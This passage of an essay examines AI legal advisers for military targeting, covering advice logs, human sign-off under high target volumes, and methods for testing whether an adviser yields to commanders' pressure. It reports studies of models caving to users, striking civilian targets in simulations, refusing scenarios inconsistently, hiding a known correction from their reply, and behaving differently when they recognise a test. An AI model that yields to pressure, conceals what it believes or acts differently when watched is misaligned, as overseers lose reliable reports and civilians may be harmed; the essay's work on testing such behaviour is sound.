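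The log mainly protects against commanders repeating a request until the adviser approves it. A colonel who receives an approval could see that it followed 19 refusals and would know it was worth little. An investigator could also find out who supplied the claim that a building was empty. OLC keeps a file for each signed opinion with the request and the agencies' views, but that file need not show how often somebody asked for a different answer.

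A log holds only what people enter into the system. An officer can use a private phone, or settle the matter in a corridor and then ask the model a single well-prepared question. Governments can also decide to keep fewer records. Shaub describes a White House policy, introduced after the opinion on the records act, that preserved text messages only if they were the "sole record of official decisionmaking". A military log would need a legal basis that the people it records cannot set aside.

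OLC keeps some advice confidential because officials would no longer ask for it early, when it helps most, if they expected every abandoned idea to be published. A commander might avoid the adviser for the same reason. The ministry could seal the records of operations that never went ahead and open them only for a formal investigation. It should keep the full record of any strike that was carried out.

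The system should automatically send some records to a higher legal office. It could do this whenever a commander proceeds against the adviser's view, or whenever an approval follows an earlier objection without any new facts. This would help counter the pressure commanders can apply by overruling or replacing the adviser, because the higher office would still have the objection. The model also would not have to decide whether to report its own users.

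The higher office must have time to read the copies and authority to act on them. If the adviser objected to 5% of 1,000 strikes in a day and commanders went ahead anyway, the office would receive 50 copies. Spending half an hour on each would occupy two lawyers on 12-hour shifts. Authority is harder to provide, because more senior lawyers can overrule the higher office too.

### The human signature and a thousand targets

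When a judge advocate signs the adviser's assessment, he or she takes professional responsibility for it, and the ban on interference then covers it. In principle, the signature also protects against every form of pressure described so far, because the lawyer can ask where a fact came from, notice a missing case or refuse to sign. This protection depends on the lawyer having enough time to do those things.

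Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that American forces, with help from the AI-enabled targeting system Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. Reviewing 1,000 targets at 15 minutes each would take 250 lawyer-hours, or about ten lawyers working nonstop for 24 hours.

| Minutes per target | Lawyer-hours for 1,000 targets | Lawyers working without pause | Lawyers on 12-hour shifts |
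|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 15 | 250 | 10.4 | 21 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 41.7 | 83 |

A force with about 5,000 judge advocates on active duty can assign 21 of them to review targets. It could even assign 83, although Hegseth has authorised up to 600 military lawyers to work as temporary immigration judges. The number of targets is therefore a weak excuse for dropping the signature. Commanders usually plan the opening strikes of a war in advance, so lawyers can do much of the review before the first day and then check only what has changed.

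Targets that appear during the fighting are harder to review. They come in bursts, and the lawyers need the right clearances and some knowledge of the area. If 400 new targets arrived within three hours, reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 100 hours of work, which would require about 33 lawyers at once.

The adviser could help by sorting the targets into clear and doubtful. If it marked 800 as clear and 200 as doubtful, lawyers could spend five minutes on each clear target and an hour on each doubtful one, such as an apartment block. This would take about 267 hours, compared with 250 if they spent 15 minutes on every target.

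Sorting fails when an error in the file makes a target look clear. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, among other causes. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If a file describes a school as a military building, a lawyer with five minutes may well sign, and so may one with an hour who checks only the legal reasoning. In such a case, requiring the file to include the date of the latest image would help more than a longer memorandum.

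Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A lawyer who has signed 300 correct assessments in a row will find it hard to read the next one with suspicion. The armed force could add a few deliberately flawed files to the queue to see whether the lawyers catch them, and limit how many assessments one lawyer may sign in a shift. If targets arrive faster than that limit allows, the commander would have to add lawyers, postpone the less urgent strikes or go ahead without a signature and answer for it, so that the system does not record a hurried click as a legal review.

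### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

Existing international rules deal mostly with weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States, though not a party, reviews new weapons under its own policy. A chatbot that assesses strikes is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but a state could reasonably review it as part of a method of warfare if its answers help determine what the force attacks.

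The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that states use exclusively for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 does cover military AI, and calls for legal reviews of it and for training that makes users less likely to overtrust it. Dozens of states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not binding and does not address who may change an AI legal adviser's instructions.

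In the summer of 2026, US senators were moving to regulate and restrict the Pentagon's development and use of AI. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the effort but argue that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians. Congress could close one gap, in legal advice, by amending its 2004 ban on Defense Department officials interfering with judge advocates' independent advice. The amendment would extend the ban to all federal officials and would also cover interference with the instructions, library and records of any AI system that judge advocates or commanders consult for legal advice.

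## How to test whether an adviser yields

An armed force can use paired tests to measure how easily an AI adviser gives way. The results are useful only if the adviser's neutral answers are good, because a model that called every strike on a hospital lawful and never changed its answer would look perfectly steady.

### Whether models know the law of armed conflict

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models fight simulated wars. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns of an air conflict, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from sending a message to bombing a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and counted strikes on purely civilian targets, which the rule of distinction forbids.

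Llama ordered at least one such strike in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7%. Among strikes on civilian targets or on shared ones such as railway stations, the average expected civilian toll rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Half of the options on the menu were military strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have made the models more aggressive. No human officers played the same game for comparison, and all three models are now old.

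*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine newer models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the countries' names removed. Each model acted as the tactical commander and wrote a plan. A panel of three models then marked the plans against checklists that experts in military law had made from the legal rules. All three were also among the nine tested, which is a weakness.

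| Model | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Models that refused more often did not always comply with the law more often. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude, yet its plans broke the law more often. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. Li, Wang and colleagues call refusal and compliance "completely decoupled". That slightly overstates the finding, since the small models both refused least and complied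 least, but a ministry choosing between large models would learn little from their refusal rates.

Both experiments tested which actions a model chooses, but an adviser has to judge a plan that somebody else has chosen. In a smaller WARBENCH check that is closer to this task, five models read 27 plans and said whether each broke the law. On average, they agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time when given the experts' checklists and 71.1% without them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest without a checklist, judging 21 of the 27 plans correctly. Its published error rates imply that it wrongly objected to two of 13 lawful plans and missed four of 14 unlawful ones. The sample is tiny, but missing more than a quarter of unlawful plans is a serious fault in an adviser, even when nobody is pressing it.

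*From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) tested only whether models refuse requests that plainly violate the law of armed conflict. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations for refusing, but requests in technical language or for computer code still exposed weaknesses. Drinkall objects that such tests leave out the grey areas, where most of an adviser's difficult work lies. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, add that AI companies' own safety tests do not cover international law or military decisions. An armed force that wants to know whether its adviser yields will therefore have to build much of the test itself.

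### Counting the flips

Suppose a tester asks the adviser neutrally about 200 planned operations, and it calls 120 of them unlawful. The tester then asks again about those 120, adding that the commander wants them approved. The adviser now calls 18 of them lawful, a flip rate of 15%.

Some of those answers might have changed by chance, so the tester also repeats the neutral question, and three of the 120 answers change (2.5%). The difference between the two rates, 12.5 percentage points, is the estimated effect of pressure. With only 120 cases, the true effect could plausibly be between about 5 and 20 points.

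Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this kind of control on eleven commercial models. They replayed each conversation with only the line of pressure deleted. The correction can be large, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers to hard arithmetic questions without any pressure.

The tester should also put each version of each case to the adviser many times. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) took 20 answers per question. They point out that if a model gives way in a fifth of conversations, its most probable answer is still to hold firm, so a tester who looks only at that answer will record no yielding. A commander who opens several conversations is likely to get at least one in which the adviser gives way.

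The tester should report close cases separately, because an average over easy cases can hide how much an adviser yields on hard ones. Huang and Zhang had the models judge 240 short moral stories and measured how far a user's mildly worded opposing opinion moved them. The effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's neutral answers were divided than on those where it always answered the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points overall but by 91.7 points on the ten stories closest to its dividing line. A test made up of hospitals and tank depots would give a reassuring figure, but it would be little help in predicting whether the adviser would yield on the apartment block with the relay on its roof.

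### Pressing the other way

A second set of conversations should have a user who hopes the operation is unlawful, such as a staff officer who thinks it reckless and writes, "We can't legally do this. Please confirm." Suppose the adviser changes its answer to unlawful for ten of the 80 operations it had called lawful, but for only two when the tester repeats the neutral question. The difference is eight of 80, so pressure accounts for 10 percentage points in this direction too, and the adviser is yielding to whatever the user wants. If the figure were near zero, the adviser would be leaning specifically towards approval, which is more dangerous.

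The tester should also press for approval of the 80 operations that the adviser already considers lawful. Mirtaheri and Belkin would class an unchanged answer as aligned. If some answers change to "unlawful", the adviser is contradicting the user for the sake of it, as several of Parikh's models seemed to do when a user added "right?".

### Evidence that should change the answer

A program that always printed "unlawful" would have a flip rate of zero. To detect an adviser like that, the tester needs cases in which new evidence should reverse the answer, half from unlawful to lawful and half from lawful to unlawful. For example, reliable footage might show that the residents have left the building, or that a family is cooking on the top floor.

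Suppose the adviser changes its answer correctly in 48 of 60 such cases. Subtracting the changes caused by pressure alone gives a rough measure of how well it tells the two apart:

| Adviser | Changes on decisive evidence | Changes under pressure alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 80% | 12.5% | 67.5 |
| One that never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| One that always changes its answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |

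The tester should publish both rates as well as the difference, because an adviser with rates of 97.5% and 30% would have the same difference of 67.5 percentage points while approving far more unlawful strikes.

Real models trade the ability to resist a user's suggestion against the ability to accept reliable information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Opus therefore looks like a much better adviser if the test includes only users' suggestions. Instructions against sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt suggestions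 from either kind of source.

Training can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to keep correct answers when a user objected. On fact-checking questions, it gave way 33 points less often but also became about 50 points less likely to correct its own mistakes when shown real evidence. Training it on both skills at once improved both on three of four sets of questions. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for models that hear other models' opinions, and argues that new information can improve both abilities, while rewording the prompt only improves one by weakening the other.

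A legal adviser should be slower than Sonnet to adopt a trusted source's verdict. Half of the suggestions in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues were wrong, and an approval from division without reasons deserves only modest weight. The evidence cases should therefore contain the footage or the missing statute itself. It is also worth presenting the same evidence once as a document and once in the commander's own words, because all four models tested by Ma and colleagues corrected fewer mistakes when a reference note was presented as the user's opinion.

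### What to vary

Pressure in a headquarters takes several forms, and an adviser may resist one and give way to another. The tester can add each form separately to the same neutral message:

| Feature | What the tester adds | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The sender is a general instead of a captain | The same answer |
| Deadline | "You have two minutes" | The same conclusion in fewer words |
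| Number of turns | Up to 25 objections with no new facts | The same answer |
| Assumed facts | "Assume the building is empty" | An answer that begins "If the building is empty" |
| A superior's opinion | "Division's lawyer says it's fine" | The same conclusion, with a request for the lawyer's reasons |

A test that changes two things at once can produce a false result. SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues, suggested that models give way more when a user objects before they answer than when the user objects afterwards. But in its two mildest versions, only the early objection named the answer the user wanted. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named it, and tested small open-weight models. Naming the wanted answer raised agreement with the user by 14 to 50 points, and once both objections named it, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. A tester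 who compared a captain asking "Are you sure?" with a general writing "I say it's lawful" could make the same mistake by attributing the difference to rank, when only the general named the wanted answer.

The test needs both opposing opinions and expressions of doubt, however. Across ten of Huang and Zhang's models, the ones that shifted most when a user stated an opposing opinion were not generally the ones that shifted most when a user only expressed doubt. GPT-5 mini shifted by 38 points in response to an opposing opinion and 5 in response to doubt, while Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 13 and 22. A ministry that chose its adviser only by asking "Are you sure?" might pick the one most easily swayed by a colonel's opinion.

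Tests should also include long conversations, because an adviser that holds its position early may yield later. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one model played a stubborn, mistaken user who replied to whatever the model under test had just written. On questions containing a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had accepted the user's claim in 25% of conversations by the fifth turn and in 65% by the twenty-fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 51% to 97%. These figures include a few questions that the models got wrong at the start. Emotional appeals weakened the tested model's position more often than other tactics did, so the simulated commander should sometimes mention soldiers who died that morning.

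A test question can also mention a superior's opinion as part of a story. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), some questions take the form "My doctor told me X, is she right?" instead of opening with a statement of authority. A military version might be, "I ran this past the division lawyer at breakfast and she was happy with it. Anything you'd add?"

The form of the question can distort the count of how often an adviser yields. When Huang and Zhang asked yes-or-no questions, pressure often pushed models towards "no", whichever way the question was phrased. A tester who asked only "Is this strike lawful?" could then miss some yielding, because approving the strike requires a "yes". Half of the questions should ask whether the strike is unlawful, and the main measure should be the adviser's ordinary written answer.

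Suppose the test has 200 cases, each written in ten versions (a neutral question, its repeat, and eight kinds of pressure). Collecting 20 answers to each version gives 40,000 answers. A model can produce those in a day, but lawyers cannot read them all. Another model will have to mark most of them while people check a sample, as Tang and colleagues did. Their human reader agreed with the automated judge on 88 of 100 replies.

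### Scoring disputed law

Lawyers have to decide which answers are right before anyone can score the adviser's competence, and they disagree about many operations. A panel of seven could include serving and retired judge advocates, academics and lawyers from an allied force. Each would read the file alone and write down the probability that the operation is lawful before seeing the adviser's answers or each other's. If a ministry used only its own lawyers, they might all be bound by the same OLC opinion, and the panel would record the legality of the boat strikes as settled.

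When the seven specialists' probabilities are all above 80% or all below 20%, the tester can treat the case as clear and mark the adviser right or wrong. If their probabilities on another case are 20%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 60% and 75%, there is no single right answer, but the adviser should say that specialists disagree and should not claim to be 95% sure.

The test of yielding still works on that case because it compares the adviser's answers with each other. Suppose the adviser puts the probability that the operation is lawful at 40% when asked neutrally and at 65% when the commander is impatient. Both figures lie within the panel's range, but the facts and the law are the same in both conversations, so at least one of the answers reflects the commander's mood.

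On clear cases, the tester should also record whether each flip corrected a mistake or introduced one, because the flip rate alone doesn't show this. Of the 18 operations in the example that changed to "lawful", the panel might find that four had been lawful all along, so the adviser was correcting a mistake in those cases. Huang and Zhang saw both patterns on arithmetic questions, where the right answer is certain. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the sum and corrected itself, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work and abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

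The panel can write checklists for the automated judge, an approach that helped considerably in WARBENCH. A checklist for proportionality needs some care, because one that produces a firm yes or no would hide the disagreement the panel was set up to record.

### Approvals hidden in the wording

An adviser can give way without reversing its conclusion. "The strike would probably be unlawful" might become "The strike raises some concerns, although a commander could reasonably take a different view." An officer in a hurry will read the second sentence as permission.

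Tang and colleagues scored every reply from 4, for openly rejecting the user's claim, down to 0, for asserting it. A reply that kept its general position but made a soft concession scored 2, and one that mostly agreed with the user while burying the correct position scored 1. They separately recorded whether each reply included the correct position at all. A military version of the test would check whether the adviser's reply still includes the warning about the unsourced evacuation report after the fifth objection.

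The tester should also compare the adviser's stated confidence in neutral conversations with its confidence under pressure. If its confidence that a strike is unlawful drops from 85% to 55%, it has given up most of its position. The tester can also show officers the answers without the conversations and ask whether they would take each one as clearance to strike. If they take more of the answers written under pressure as clearance, the adviser's wording has had the effect of approval.

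A tester who can read the adviser's chain of thought may find the correct answer there even when the adviser yields. In one of Tang and colleagues' conversations, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, and DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed. In its reasoning, the model had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed where the model gave in.

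### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may resist a simulated commander more firmly than a real one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model scored highest in its range. The researchers asked directly, so models may recognise tests less often when unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one set of alignment tests.

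Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found little effect in open-weight models, and another in which reasoning about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. A model that doesn't mention a test may still be affected by it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which learned about safety tests during training may behave more safely without mentioning a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

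A test case such as "Nation A plans to strike Building B" is obviously an exercise, because real files have typing errors, irrelevant annexes and three names for the same village. The best test cases would be old conversations from the adviser's log, replayed with only the commander's wishes changed. A separate copy of the model can then rate how artificial each case looks. If the adviser changes its answer to suit the commander in 5% of the cases that look artificial and 20% of those that look real, the 20% figure is the better guide to how it will behave in use.

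Armed forces also run constant exercises on the same networks they use in war, which makes tests easier to disguise. But a model used to exercises may mistake a real strike for another exercise and treat the deaths as imaginary.

### What a pass cannot show

An adviser that flips in none of 120 cases could still have a true flip rate of up to about 2.5% (roughly 3 divided by 120, at 95% confidence). Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. If 1% of those strikes had been unlawful and a commander had pressed for approval of each, an adviser with that flip rate would have wrongly approved about three of them. A fixed set of test messages also doesn't capture how commanders learn which phrases work.

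Any change to the model, its system prompt or its library can alter the result, so the force would have to repeat the test after each one. A pass also doesn't show whether the facts in a real file are true.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that static tests reveal little about how a system behaves in a hierarchy under time pressure, and that states should test the model together with its data, operators, chain of command and pace of operations. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to check a target. Even a careful warning would be useless to someone with 20 seconds if it came in the adviser's fourth paragraph. An armed force could run exercises in which a real staff plans an unlawful strike that the commander is known to want, and the adviser objects. It would then count how often the strike goes ahead.

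Judge advocates should take the paired test too, because nobody can say whether 12.5 points is good or bad without knowing how often human lawyers yield. Lawyers would remember a case they had seen before, so half would get the neutral version and half would get the version with an impatient general.
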